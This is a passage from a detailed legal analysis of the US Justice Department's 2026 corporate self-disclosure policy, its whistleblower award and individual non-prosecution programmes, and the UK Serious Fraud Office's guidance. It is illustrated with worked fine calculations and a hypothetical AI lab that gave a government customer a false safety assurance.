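Part III is for companies that qualify for neither of the first two, including those that did not report and those that reported but did not fully cooperate. Prosecutors choose the form and length of the resolution, the compliance work it requires and the size of the penalty. The discount on the penalty can't exceed 50 per cent. If a company cooperated fully and put matters right, prosecutors will normally apply the discount to the low end of the penalty range. Otherwise they can start higher.

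The policy doesn't mention DPAs as a separate outcome. Beveridge & Diamond find it unclear whether the Department still intends to use them or now prefers NPAs.

### What the discounts are worth

The value of the discounts depends on the size of the fine. Suppose a company with more than 1,000 employees made $40 million from a fraud that a senior executive took part in.

The Sentencing Guidelines begin with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offence, up to $150 million. The table figure is the largest in some large bribery cases, but this example assumes that the gain is, so the base fine is $40 million.

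The next step is to calculate a culpability score, which starts at 5 for every company. This company gains 4 points for its size and the executive's involvement, and loses 2 for cooperating and accepting responsibility, which leaves 7. Under the Guidelines, a score of 7 has a minimum multiplier of 1.4 and a maximum of 2.8, so the fine range runs from $56 million ($40 million × 1.4) to $112 million ($40 million × 2.8).

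The CEP then determines how much of that the company pays. The totals below assume the company gives up its $40 million gain in every case and exclude compensation for victims.

| Outcome | Starting point | Discount | Fine | Fine plus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part I | none | none | $0 | $40 million |
| Part II | $56 million | 50–75% | $14–28 million | $54–68 million |
| Part III, full cooperation and remediation | usually $56 million | 0–50% | $28–56 million | $68–96 million |
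| Part III, other cases | $56–112 million | 0–50% | $28–112 million | $68–152 million |

Under the 2025 policy, a near-miss company would have paid a $14 million fine, at least $14 million less than a company that had not reported. Since March 2026 that gap can disappear, because the highest fine for a near miss is now the same as the lowest fine under Part III. The near-miss company still gets a short NPA without a monitor.

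Holding the score at 7 understates the reward for some companies that report. The Guidelines deduct 5 points instead of 2 if a company reports promptly, before any imminent threat of exposure, and then cooperates and accepts responsibility. A company that did so but fell under Part II because of an aggravating factor would score 4, with a minimum multiplier of 0.8. The low end of its fine range would fall to $32 million, and its fine to between $8 million and $16 million. A company that reported too late, as Extreme Networks did, would not get the larger deduction.

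The best Part III result may also be hard to reach. According to Andrews and colleagues, no company that settled a foreign bribery case under the 2023 policy without a timely, voluntary report received the full 50 per cent discount, even where its cooperation would almost certainly have earned the maximum under earlier versions of the policy. AAR and Albemarle each received 45 per cent, which would mean a fine of $30.8 million in the example.

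The $28 million difference between the first row and the best Part III result may still not persuade a company to report. For a company that cares only about money and expects a declination, reporting costs a certain $40 million, while staying silent costs nothing unless prosecutors find out, and at least $68 million if they do. Silence is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds about 59 per cent (40 divided by 68), or about 26 per cent if being caught would lead to the worst outcome in the table, $152 million. Legal fees and the risk of missing a declination make reporting less attractive. The prospect of a conviction makes it more attractive, especially for a lab that depends on government work, because losing public contracts could cost it more than any of these fines. Leniency works much better when companies expect to be caught, which is more likely when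 an employee has a reason to go to prosecutors.

### A declination with individuals charged

Balt SAS, a French maker of medical devices, received the first declination under the department-wide policy. It had reported bribes paid to a senior doctor at a state-owned hospital in Reims. Willkie's *DOJ declines to prosecute medical device company Balt for FCPA violations* (2026) puts the bribes at about $602,000. Prosecutors allege that a Belgian consulting company passed on the money in a conspiracy that ran from 2017 until around September 2023.

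On 4 March 2026 a federal grand jury in California indicted David Ferrera and Marc Tilman on bribery and money-laundering charges. Willkie (2026) describes them as former owners of a Californian company that sold coils for treating brain aneurysms. The headline of the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Resolves Foreign Bribery Investigation with Balt SAS* calls them a "Healthcare Executive and Sales Consultant". The declination letter to Balt is dated 17 March. Two days later the Department announced the declination and revealed the indictment together (*DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026).

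Balt gave up its profit of about $1.21 million and paid no American fine. But according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Bribery Declination Offers Blueprint for Global Medtech M&A* (2026), French authorities imposed penalties of €1.77 million, more than it paid in the United States. A declination binds only the Department, so a company whose offence crossed a border has to consider how other governments will respond to its disclosure.

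In July, prosecutors also declined to charge Campus Eye, an American eye-care business, over suspected kickbacks and health-care fraud. On the same day, the law firm Bass Berry reports, they announced an indictment of the founder of a related practice. In both cases they prosecuted individuals but not the company, much as Blanche had described the policy's purpose. Balt's profit was small, though, so its case is little evidence of whether a company with tens of millions at stake would do the same.

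### What the policy leaves uncertain

The largest exception to the promise is for aggravating circumstances, which include the nature and seriousness of the offence, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was, how much harm it caused, and the company's criminal record. Only the criminal record has anything close to a clear threshold, and the Department keeps changing it. Under Monaco's 2022 memo, prosecutors focused on criminal cases from the previous ten years and civil or regulatory ones from the previous five, anywhere in the corporate family. The 2025 policy counted only criminal cases over similar misconduct by the same entity in the past five years. The 2026 version counts any criminal case from the past five years and similar misconduct from any time.

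Earlier versions also listed senior management's involvement and a large profit as aggravating factors, but the 2025 and 2026 lists omit both. This should make it easier for a board to report its own chief executive, although prosecutors could still call an executive's crime egregious. The severity of harm may matter more to an AI lab. If a lab falsely certified a model as safe and someone later used the model to hurt people, prosecutors could refuse a declination even if the lab had reported the false statement within a week.

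A company must also report promptly, even though it may not find out until months later how widespread the misconduct was. Johnson, Stanford and colleagues (2026) note in *DOJ Issues First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy, Superseding Component-Specific Programs* that a qualifying company receives its declination only when the government's investigation ends. On 24 February 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan had begun offering a conditional declination within weeks of a report of financial crime, but the department-wide policy replaced their programme two weeks later. Under the new policy, prosecutors should try to establish early whether a company is eligible and are encouraged to tell the company where appropriate, but they have no deadline.

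Although the policy says that prosecutors "will" decline to prosecute a company that meets its conditions, the Department's manual says that its policies give nobody rights to enforce in court. If prosecutors decide that a report was late or that cooperation fell short, the company can argue with them and appeal to their superiors, but it can't sue for a declination. A later administration can also rewrite the policy, as administrations of both parties have done repeatedly.

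Some conduct may not be criminal. WilmerHale warns that a company hoping for a declination may get a near miss instead, after telling the Department about conduct that prosecutors would otherwise never have discovered and that the company could have defended in good faith. For the lab, much would depend on what the person who wrote the assurance knew. An honest mistake about a test result isn't fraud, and a lab that reports one as a suspected crime gives prosecutors a reason to look for intent.

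A declination covers only the company, not the people whose conduct the company reports. Since April 2024 the Criminal Division has run a pilot for participants in certain corporate crimes who report themselves. The Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement* page says that they will receive a non-prosecution agreement if they cooperate fully, return what they gained and compensate victims. The company's report does not count as the salesperson's, so the salesperson at the lab would have to report separately, perhaps against the employer's wishes.

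### The British alternative

The UK's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes the most serious fraud and bribery in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, offers companies a smaller reward but lets them talk first. Under its *SFO Cooperation Guidance* (2025), updated on 13 October 2026, the office will invite a company that reports promptly and cooperates fully to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), unless exceptional circumstances apply. A British DPA needs a court's approval. A company that does everything right can therefore expect to negotiate a suspended prosecution, whereas under the US rules it could expect no charge.

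The British guidance is clearer on some points of procedure. The office promises to contact a company within 48 business hours of a report and to decide within six months whether to investigate. It counts a report to another agency only if the company tells the office at the same time or immediately afterwards. Like US prosecutors, it wants to know which individuals were involved.

The main change is that a company's lawyers can now meet the UK Serious Fraud Office's director of legal services, possibly without naming the company, while it is still deciding whether to report. The American policy sets out no such route. In *UK SFO Offers Companies Early Dialogue but the Self-Reporting Dilemma Remains* (2026), WilmerHale welcomes the change but describes it as a formal version of what already happened, and doubts how much an anonymous conversation can achieve. The lawyers will get a vague answer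 unless they describe the facts in detail, which may let the office work out who the client is. Staff will record the contact and share the record with the office's Intelligence Division, and the guidance doesn't explain how the office will treat what it learns from an anonymous approach.

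## What an employee gains by reporting to prosecutors

A company that made $40 million from a crime and expects a declination if it reports the crime still saves money on average by staying silent, unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 59 per cent. Prosecutors can raise that chance by paying people who know about the crime to report it. The Justice Department's Criminal Division has offered such payments since 1 August 2024 under its Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program (the "awards pilot"), which it plans to run for three years.

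An employee whose tip leads to a forfeiture of more than $1 million may receive up to 30 per cent of it. In a forfeiture, the government takes money or property tied to a crime, and a federal statute lets the attorney general pay for information that leads to one. A newer programme, WHIP, pays sooner but far less. People who took part in the crime usually can't collect from either programme, though the Criminal Division promises not to prosecute some of them if they come forward.

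### What the employee has to provide

The Department of Justice's original guidance for the pilot (2024) requires the employee to provide original information voluntarily, tell the whole truth and cooperate with the investigation.

Original information is something the employee knows first-hand or has worked out independently, that isn't public, and that the Department doesn't already have. If prosecutors are already investigating, a tip can still qualify if it adds materially to what they know. At the lab that misled a government customer, the researcher could give prosecutors the test result, the date the manager received it, and the manager's remark that it "probably won't replicate". Prosecutors might not find that remark in the lab's emails.

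An employee's report is voluntary if they make it before the government asks them about the subject and they have no duty to report under an agreement connected with a criminal or civil enforcement case. This test is easier to meet than the one for companies. If procurement regulations require a contractor to report, the company may lose its credit for self-disclosure, but that duty doesn't by itself disqualify the company's employees.

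The definition requires the tip to arrive "in the absence of any government investigation". That is hard to reconcile with another passage, where the Department allows awards for tips that contribute significantly to an existing investigation. An employee who comes forward after the first subpoena can't be sure which passage prosecutors will apply.

The employee signs the report under penalty of perjury and must disclose any part they played in the misconduct. Cooperation can include interviews, documents, testimony at trial and "working in a proactive manner" under the supervision of federal agents, which might mean recording a colleague. An employee with a lawyer can report anonymously at first, but the Department can ask for the name at any time and must have it before it pays. The Department promises to keep the name confidential unless, for example, it has to disclose the name to a defendant.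 Even if the name stays confidential, colleagues could identify a researcher who was the only person to run a test described in the report.

The tip must also have led to the forfeiture, either by prompting an investigation or by contributing significantly to one already under way. A tip also counts if the employee reported internally and the company passed the information to prosecutors, as long as the employee also sends it to them within 120 days. An employee can therefore earn an award from a case that the employer reported.

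### Who cannot collect

The Department will not pay:

- anyone who meaningfully took part in the crime, including by directing, planning or initiating it or knowingly profiting from it;
- officers, directors, trustees and partners who learned of the misconduct because someone told them of allegations, or through the company's own procedures for detecting violations;
- employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, if the information came from that work;
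- people at outside firms that the company hired for compliance, audit or an investigation, and public accountants who learned of a client's misconduct during a required audit;
- people who learned the information through a privileged conversation with a lawyer, unless the rules of legal ethics would allow its disclosure;
- law enforcement staff, their close relatives, and foreign officials;
- anyone who obtained the information by committing a crime, or who lies to the Department or withholds significant facts.

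The bar on participants has an exception for those who were "plainly among the least culpable". An assistant at the lab who sent the false assurance on a manager's instructions, half suspecting that something was wrong, might still qualify for a reduced award. A salesperson who knew the assurance was false and received a special bonus for closing the deal probably would not, because the Department treats such a bonus, unlike ordinary pay, as profit from the scheme. The Department can also refuse an award to a manager who did not take part but ignored warning signs among the staff who did.

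Without the bars on officers and compliance staff, a compliance officer could earn more by taking a complaint to prosecutors than by dealing with it. The Department lifts these bars, and those on outside investigators and accountants, when the person reasonably believes that a report is necessary to prevent criminal conduct likely to harm national security, result in violent crime, or cause imminent physical or financial harm. It also lifts them when the person reasonably believes that the company is doing something that will impede an investigation.

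Officers and the company's compliance and audit staff can also become eligible 120 days after they report the matter to a supervisor or the company's senior legal or compliance officers, or 120 days after they learn of it in circumstances suggesting that those people already knew.

The exception for imminent harm applies only if the harm would come from a crime by the person or company reported. A compliance officer who fears that the lawful release of an AI model will help someone make a virus can't rely on it. None of these exceptions lifts the separate bar on privileged information, so the lab's own lawyers would generally remain ineligible.

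### Which crimes count

The Department of Justice designed the pilot to fill gaps between existing programmes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, already paid for tips about breaches of securities law. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the proceeds (a qui tam action). According to the Department's fact sheet, *Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024), the pilot therefore focused on areas such as foreign bribery by privately held companies and fraud against private health insurers.

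In May 2025 the Criminal Division's head, Matthew Galeotti, added four areas, which National Law Review's *DOJ Adds Procurement Fraud, Tariff, Sanctions and Immigration Violations* lists in Galeotti's words. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)* (2025) attributes the revision to the Trump administration's new enforcement priorities. The Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*, a web page updated on 6 October 2026, gives the current list:

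| Subject area | Covered since |
|---|---|
| Certain crimes involving financial institutions | August 2024 |
| Foreign corruption involving companies | August 2024 |
| Domestic corruption involving companies | August 2024 |
| Federal health care offences | August 2024, widened in May 2025 |
| Fraud against the United States | May 2025, as "procurement and federal program fraud" |
| Trade, tariff and customs fraud | May 2025 |
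| Immigration offences by companies | May 2025 |
| Corporate offences involving sanctions, support for terrorism, or cartels and other transnational criminal organisations | May 2025 |

The list has no general category for fraud, so it matters that the lab gave its false assurance to a government customer.

For more than a year, the category covering that kind of fraud probably offered employees little. The Department refused to pay anyone who could have won an award from another programme for the same information, and many people who know about procurement fraud can bring a qui tam action. According to Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program's Bar on "Other Program" Claimants* (2026), the Department changed this rule on 30 July 2026, so that employees now lose eligibility only if they receive an award elsewhere for substantially the same misconduct. The Department can still reduce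 or deny an award that would duplicate another.

As a result, Sidley expects whistleblowers' lawyers to report to several agencies at once. The change may not help employees who reported earlier, because the original guidance applies the rules in force on the day they submitted their information.

### How much the award can be

The award is up to 30 per cent of the first $100 million in net forfeiture, plus up to 5 per cent of the next $400 million. The Department pays nothing on amounts above $500 million. If several people qualify in the same case, they share the total.

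| Net forfeiture | 30% of the first $100 million | 5% of the next $400 million | Maximum award |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $7.5 million | none | $7.5 million |
| $40 million | $12 million | none | $12 million |
| $150 million | $30 million | $2.5 million | $32.5 million |
| $600 million | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million |

These are maximum awards. The Department presumes it will pay the full 30 per cent only on the first $10 million, and only once it has decided an award is appropriate and found no reason to reduce it. For a $40 million forfeiture, this presumption covers $3 million of the possible $12 million. The rest depends on how useful the information was and how much the employee helped. The Department may pay more to someone who first reported through the company's internal channels or who suffered unusual hardship. It may pay less to someone who delayed unreasonably,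 for instance by coming forward only after learning of an investigation.

Fines don't count towards an award. According to Foley & Lardner's *Understanding the Risk vs. Reward of Department of Justice's Corporate Criminal Whistleblower*, prosecutors can forfeit only money that came from the offence or was substantially involved in it, which may be less than the loss the offence caused. A crime that does great damage but earns the company little could therefore produce a small award or none. The net forfeiture must also be more than $1 million. Extreme Networks, which sold equipment to a Russian weapons manufacturer, forfeited about $488,000, so a tip about it could not have earned an award. Just above that threshold, a net forfeiture of $1.1 million could bring an award of $330,000.

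The Department compensates individual victims as fully as the law allows before it pays a whistleblower, and the fact sheet defines net proceeds as what remains after those payments and the costs of the forfeiture. If a $40 million fraud had cost patients $39.5 million, the remaining $500,000 would fall below the threshold. Where the victim is a company or a government agency, the Department pays the whistleblower first, so the researcher at the lab would be paid before the government customer.

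The employee could also receive nothing if prosecutors decline to charge the company. Sidley notes that a company seeking such a declination must give up its profit through "forfeiture or disgorgement, as applicable". In disgorgement, the company hands over the profit without a forfeiture order, but the pilot requires a formal forfeiture and a deposit in the government's forfeiture fund. If prosecutors settle for disgorgement, the employee's tip may have exposed the crime without producing any money to pay an award.

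### What the Department has paid

An employee who meets every condition still has no right to an award. The Department decides whether to pay and how much, and the employee cannot appeal the decision or ask a court to review it. By its own terms, the guidance is an internal document that creates no enforceable rights.

An employee can claim an award only after the Department publishes a notice of a successful forfeiture, and then has 90 days to file a form. The Federal Bar Association's *Turning Square Corners* (2026), a newsletter for lawyers who work on whistleblower cases, reported last winter that the Department had posted no such notices and paid no awards. On 6 October 2026, more than two years after the programme launched, its web page still described the claim forms as "available soon". It seems unlikely that anyone had been paid by then.

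The Criminal Division was receiving about 30 to 60 tips a week and had received well over 1,000 by 12 December 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed eCollection eComments Requested; New Collection* (2026), a notice about its online reporting form. It is unclear how many were useful. Large criminal cases often take years, so the lack of awards doesn't show that the tips were useless or that the Department will refuse to pay. But an employee deciding whether to report has no earlier award to go by.

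The Department's Antitrust Division has moved faster with a separate programme for offences such as price-fixing and bid-rigging. Morrison Foerster's *Antitrust Division Awards First $1 Million Whistleblower Payout* (2026) reports that the programme made its first award in January 2026, paying $1 million to a person who exposed bid-rigging in online used-car auctions. The auction company, EBLOCK, had agreed to pay a criminal fine of $3.28 million. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), the programme pays between 15 and 30 per cent of the money collected, including criminal fines. The awards pilot would have paid the informant nothing from EBLOCK's fine.

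### The SEC's firmer promise

The SEC must pay a qualifying whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in a case worth more than $1 million. Foley & Lardner add that the whistleblower can ask a court to review the SEC's decision, and that the Criminal Division's pilot was the first programme of its kind to cap awards. In very large cases, the cap matters more than the percentages. If the SEC collected $600 million, it would owe at least $60 million, but the pilot could pay at most $50 million on a forfeiture of the same size.

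The SEC also has a record of paying whistleblowers, having awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 440 people by September 2024, according to the Federal Bar Association. It has since become less reliable. Between January and early September 2025 it issued 17 awards and 84 denials, its fewest awards and most denials in six years. Caroline Crenshaw, a departing commissioner, said the programme had slowed to "almost a halt". Even a mandatory award depends on officials bringing a case and accepting that the whistleblower's information led to it.

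A mandatory minimum award does not guarantee quick payment, either. Congress created a similar programme for tips about money laundering in 2021 and extended it to sanctions violations in 2022. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which runs the programme, had announced no awards by last winter.

That programme protects employees better than the awards pilot does. An employee who suffers retaliation can seek reinstatement and double back pay. The pilot creates no such claim, although other laws may. Under the pilot, the Department can respond to retaliation by denying the company cooperation credit or investigating it for obstruction, which may deter the employer but doesn't compensate the employee for lost pay.

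### Small awards, paid sooner

The Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP) shortens the long wait for payment. The Justice Department will pay $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges, without waiting for a conviction or forfeiture. The programme has $25 million (Viviani, 2026, *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*), enough for about 830 to 2,500 awards if all of it went on awards.

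The Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), the programme's web page, lists two subjects:

- federal health care offences and related crimes;
- fraud on programmes or benefits run by the Departments of Agriculture, Labor, Health and Human Services, Housing and Urban Development, Education, Veterans Affairs and War, or by the Small Business Administration.

The Department is particularly interested in hospices, home health care, day care and special services. Like the awards pilot, WHIP requires whistleblowers to provide original information voluntarily and in writing, and to cooperate fully. It excludes people who actively participated in the fraud.

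Baker (2026), in *The Joker's Wild*, accepts that whistleblowers have good reason to dislike waiting years for payment, often with their careers at risk. But he argues that WHIP largely duplicates the awards pilot, which already covers health care fraud, and partly overlaps with the False Claims Act. The pilot covers only corporate crime and forfeitures above $1 million, but he doubts this matters much if prosecutors concentrate on the largest frauds, as he thinks they should. He also expects WHIP to be less effective and less transparent than the older programmes.

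His argument about duplication is persuasive for large corporate frauds, where $30,000 adds little to a possible award of millions. It is weaker for a fraud by one person or a small day-care centre, where the pilot would pay nothing. WHIP also pays earlier, but Baker notes that the money comes only after prosecutors unseal the charges, which they may keep secret while they look for other suspects.

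Accepting an early WHIP payment could disqualify an employee from the awards pilot later. Since July, the pilot has excluded employees who receive an award from another programme for the same misconduct, and read literally, that could include a WHIP payment. The Justice Department says that WHIP recipients remain eligible for larger rewards, so it presumably doesn't intend this result. An employee with a valuable tip would still be wise to confirm this before accepting $30,000, which would be poor compensation for an AI lab researcher who lost their job.

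### An offer to employees who took part

An employee who meaningfully took part in the crime has more to fear from prosecutors and can't collect an award. The Criminal Division's 2024 pilot offers people who report themselves a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) instead. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Announces New Pilot Program Seeking Voluntary Self-Disclosures From Culpable Individuals* (2024) says the pilot aims to get culpable insiders to help prosecute other people and companies.

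This offer is firmer than the awards pilot's. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Pilot Program On Voluntary Self-Disclosures For Individuals* (2024) calls non-prosecution agreements "mandatory" for prosecutors when a person meets the conditions. Prosecutors may still choose to offer one to a person who doesn't meet them, according to a summary on JD Supra.

The conditions exclude many of the people prosecutors most want to convict. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division's Voluntary Self-Disclosures Pilot Program for Individuals* bars chief executives, chief financial officers, domestic officials, high-level foreign officials, and anyone who organised or led the scheme. At the lab, the salesperson might qualify, but the manager who dictated the false assurance probably would not.

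The misconduct must also be unknown to the Department. If the lab has already reported the false assurance, the salesperson can no longer count on an NPA, and the lab will be giving prosecutors facts about its staff to earn its own credit. A salesperson who hears that the company's lawyers want an interview therefore has reason to see their own lawyer quickly.

If the Department of Justice finds an applicant too culpable for an award, it will consider that person for an NPA without a separate application. Someone who played only a minimal part may receive both an award and an NPA. After the CEP took effect in March 2026, the Department still listed the NPA programme on its corporate enforcement page and invited individuals to report themselves.

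### Proposals in the UK

The UK is considering paying whistleblowers to secure more corporate convictions. Hodge (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers*, that white-collar crime lawyers saw the plan as a significant and "inevitable" step. If the UK adopts it, companies deciding whether to approach the Serious Fraud Office will have to consider, as American companies already do, that an employee might be paid to report first.

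## The 120-day window for employer and employee

A company's report counts as voluntary only if prosecutors do not already know about the misconduct, and paying employees for tips makes it more likely that prosecutors will already know. Under the rules in force until August 2024, if the researcher at the lab had written to prosecutors on a Monday, the lab could not have earned a declination by reporting the false assurance that Friday. The law firm Perkins Coie pointed out in *DOJ Announces Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program and Introduces 120-Day Window* (2024) that a company in this position "might as well wait" to see whether prosecutors took interest in the tip.

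The earlier fine example shows why. The company made $40 million from its crime and faced a minimum fine of $56 million. If it reported after its employee did, it could get at most half off the fine, so it would pay at least $68 million, including the $40 million gain. If it said nothing, prosecutors might never contact it, and if they did, it could still get the same terms by cooperating fully.

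An employee's threat to go to the government could hurt a company as much as an actual tip. Andrews and colleagues explain that a company's report did not count as voluntary if it came after such a threat, because exposure was then imminent.

Employees, by contrast, worried that if they used the company hotline, their employer could report first and prosecutors would already have the information. Lisa Monaco, who outlined the awards in March 2024 as deputy attorney general, wanted a race in which "no one wants to be second". The law firm Covington notes that under her outline, both the company and the employee had to tell prosecutors something new. The final rules let both earn credit for the same facts.

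### The amendment of August 2024

When the Criminal Division launched the awards pilot, it also amended its self-disclosure policy for companies. The Department of Justice's *Temporary Amendment to the Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* applies when an employee reports misconduct internally and also tips off prosecutors. The company could still qualify for a presumption of declination, even if the tip reached prosecutors first, as long as it reported to them within 120 days of receiving the internal report and met the policy's other requirements.

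According to Perkins Coie, this was the first time the Department had set an official deadline for a company seeking that presumption. Until then a company had to be "reasonably prompt", a term the policy did not define.

The amendment applied only to the Criminal Division. Covington pointed out that the US attorneys' offices still did not treat a report as voluntary if the government already knew of the misconduct. Two companies that received the same hotline complaint could therefore get very different results, depending on which prosecutors took the case.

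The Criminal Division copied the exception into its May 2025 policy almost unchanged. It kept the phrase "presumption of a declination", although elsewhere in the policy it now promised that prosecutors "will decline" to charge a qualifying company. On a literal reading, a company that relied on the window had a weaker promise than one that reported before any tip. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

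### The 2026 wording

The department-wide policy of March 2026 extended the exception to nearly all federal prosecutors, which addressed most of Covington's complaint. It also made the deadline stricter. Paul Weiss notes that the 2025 text allowed 120 days after the internal report, while the new policy requires reporting "as soon as reasonably practicable but no later than 120 days" after it.

Suppose the researcher uses the lab's hotline on 1 June. The lab must report by 29 September at the latest. Under the 2025 wording, a lab that found the incriminating emails by 20 June could have waited until late September and still met the deadline, but prosecutors can now ask why it needed the extra three months.

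Beveridge & Diamond, in the National Law Review, quote the policy as requiring a report within this period "even when a company has not yet completed an internal investigation".

The Department of Justice's web page on the awards pilot, updated on 6 October 2026, still describes the window as 120 days and leaves out the newer phrase. But it includes the condition that the company must report "before the Department contacts the company", which the 2024 and 2025 versions of the exception do not spell out.

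### The employee's 120 days

Under the pilot's original guidance, an employee who reports internally has 120 days to send the same information to prosecutors. If the company reports it too, the Department of Justice treats the employee's information as having arrived on the day of the internal report.

If the researcher uses the hotline on 1 June, the lab reports on 1 August and the researcher writes to prosecutors on 15 September, prosecutors will already have known about the false assurance for six weeks. They still treat the researcher's tip as if it arrived on 1 June, so it can count as original. The researcher can also claim credit for a forfeiture that results from the lab's report.

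This backdating applies only if the company reports. If the lab doesn't report and a colleague writes to prosecutors in July, a researcher who waits until September can't rely on the June date and has to show that the tip adds materially to what prosecutors already have. An employee who doubts that the employer will report should therefore not wait the full 120 days. The employee can report internally and to prosecutors on the same day, and the Department can still increase the award for the internal report.

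Under the guidance, information that an employee provides only after prosecutors ask for it normally isn't voluntary. It still counts as voluntary if the employee had already reported the matter to the employer and responds to prosecutors within 120 days of that report.

What counts as an internal report is less clear. To get the earlier date, an employee must have used the company's "internal whistleblower, legal, or compliance procedures". The rule about answering prosecutors' questions requires only a report to the employer, and the 2024 amendment for companies doesn't define the term. At a lab where researchers raise problems in group chats, a message to a manager might start the 120 days for one purpose but not for another. A formal complaint to the legal department would avoid this uncertainty.

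Compliance and audit staff must wait 120 days before they can become eligible for an award, and that wait may end at the same time as the company's window. If the lab's compliance officer told a supervisor about the hotline complaint on the day it came in, the officer would become eligible just as the lab's window closed. If a company lets the deadline pass, more people may therefore be eligible to be paid for a tip.

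### Four sequences of events

The timeline below shows four possible sequences of events for the researcher and the lab. It assumes that the false assurance was a crime, that the lab cooperates fully and remedies the misconduct, and that there are no aggravating circumstances.

| | Internal report first | Government first | Government only | Prosecutors contact the lab first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
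| Day 0 | Researcher uses the hotline | Researcher writes to prosecutors | Researcher writes to prosecutors | Researcher uses the hotline |
| Day 30 | Researcher writes to prosecutors | Researcher uses the hotline | No internal report | Researcher writes to prosecutors |
| Day 60 | Lab reports | Lab reports | Lab finds the fraud in an audit and reports | Prosecutors contact the lab |
| Day 75 | | | | Lab reports |
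| Latest day for the lab to report | Day 120 | Day 150 | No window | Before the contact on day 60 |
| What the lab keeps | Declination | Declination, on the better reading | Near-miss terms | Near-miss terms at best |
| What the researcher keeps | Chance of an award, possibly increased | Chance of an award, with less claim to an increase | Chance of an award | Chance of an award, possibly increased |

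When the sequence begins with an internal report, the lab must still show that it reported to prosecutors as soon as was reasonably practicable. Cozen O'Connor's *DOJ’s Unified Corporate Self‑Disclosure Policy* (2026) warns that a company can lose its declination if a tip reaches the government first and the company reports after the 120 days. Without a tip, a lab that missed day 120 would face only the ordinary test of promptness, under which prosecutors had accepted most reports made within about six months. The Department keeps tips confidential, so the lab probably wouldn't know which test applied.

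If the researcher goes to the government first, the lab's 120 days start from the later internal report. Perkins Coie read the 2024 amendment as covering only employees who report internally and then go to prosecutors. But the amendment requires both reports without specifying their order, so the lab has the better argument that it is covered. The researcher can still receive an award in either case, though the Department considers whether the internal report came before or at the same time as the tip when deciding whether to increase it.

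If the researcher tells only the government, the lab has no internal report from which to count the 120 days. The law firm Davis Polk describes the 2026 exception as applying to an internal report "and/or" a tip, which suggests a tip alone might be enough. But Guidepost Solutions, a consultancy, quotes the deadline as running from the "whistleblower's internal report", so the lab would be unwise to rely on the broader reading. It can still get near-miss terms by reporting in good faith. In the fine example, that means paying $54 million to $68 million instead of $40 million.

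The texts also leave a gap when the internal report and the report to prosecutors come from different people. Suppose the researcher reports only internally and a colleague writes to prosecutors without telling anyone at the lab. Covington thought that additional whistleblowers would not make a company lose its credit, but the 2024 and 2025 versions refer to a whistleblower who makes both reports, and in this case neither person has made both.

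Prosecutors can cut the lab's window short by contacting the lab, though the researcher would keep the full 120 days. If prosecutors received the researcher's tip on day 30 and called the lab on day 31, the lab would then be too late for a declination, according to the Department's web page.

The policy is less clear when the lab has only learned that exposure is close. In 2024 Covington asked whether a company could use the window after an employee announced a plan to go to prosecutors or the press, since the policy still required a report before any "imminent threat of disclosure". Davis Polk reads the 2026 exception as lifting that requirement. This reading seems right for a threat to tell prosecutors, because it would be odd to protect a company after a tip but not after the warning of one. It is more doubtful for a threat to tell the press. Extreme Networks reported because it expected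 press coverage and received only near-miss terms, though nothing suggests that it had a window from an internal report.

After prosecutors contact the lab, it might still seek near-miss terms. McDermott's *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* lists conduct already known to the Department as one kind of near miss. But the lab would have to persuade prosecutors that it was reporting in good faith and not just responding to their inquiry. If it failed, its discount could not exceed 50 per cent.

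### When silence is still cheaper

The window preserves a company's chance of a declination, but the company must still decide whether to seek one. In the example of the fine, a company that reports and receives a declination gives up its $40 million gain. A company that stays silent and is caught loses the gain and pays the $56 million fine, a total of $96 million. If *p* is the chance of being caught, silence costs *p* × $96 million on average. Staying silent is cheaper than reporting if *p* is below 40/96, or about 42 per cent.

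According to Cooley's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026), the policy does not protect a company from civil liability or from action by other agencies such as the SEC. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, similarly warned that reporting to the federal government alone may not "get you off the hook", Cozen O'Connor reports.

Suppose lawsuits, legal fees and other penalties add $20 million whether the company reports or is caught. Reporting then costs a total of $60 million and being caught costs $116 million, so silence is cheaper if the chance of being caught is below 60/116, or about 52 per cent. The added cost favours silence because a company that reports is certain to pay it.

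If a company that is caught can halve its fine by cooperating, and there are no other costs, the threshold is the 59 per cent (40/68) calculated earlier.

Now suppose that awards for employees raise the chance of being caught from 30 to 45 per cent:

| Assumption | Cost of reporting | Cost if caught | Silence is cheaper below | Average cost of silence at 30% | Average cost of silence at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
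| Full $56 million fine, no other costs | $40 million | $96 million | 42% | $28.8 million | $43.2 million |
| Full fine, $20 million of other costs | $60 million | $116 million | 52% | $34.8 million | $52.2 million |
| Fine halved for cooperation, no other costs | $40 million | $68 million | 59% | $20.4 million | $30.6 million |

The awards make reporting cheaper than silence only for a company that expects the full fine and no other costs, and then by just $3.2 million. With $20 million of other costs, silence still saves $7.8 million on average. A company that expects to halve its fine saves $9.4 million by staying silent, and would report only if the awards almost doubled its chance of being caught.

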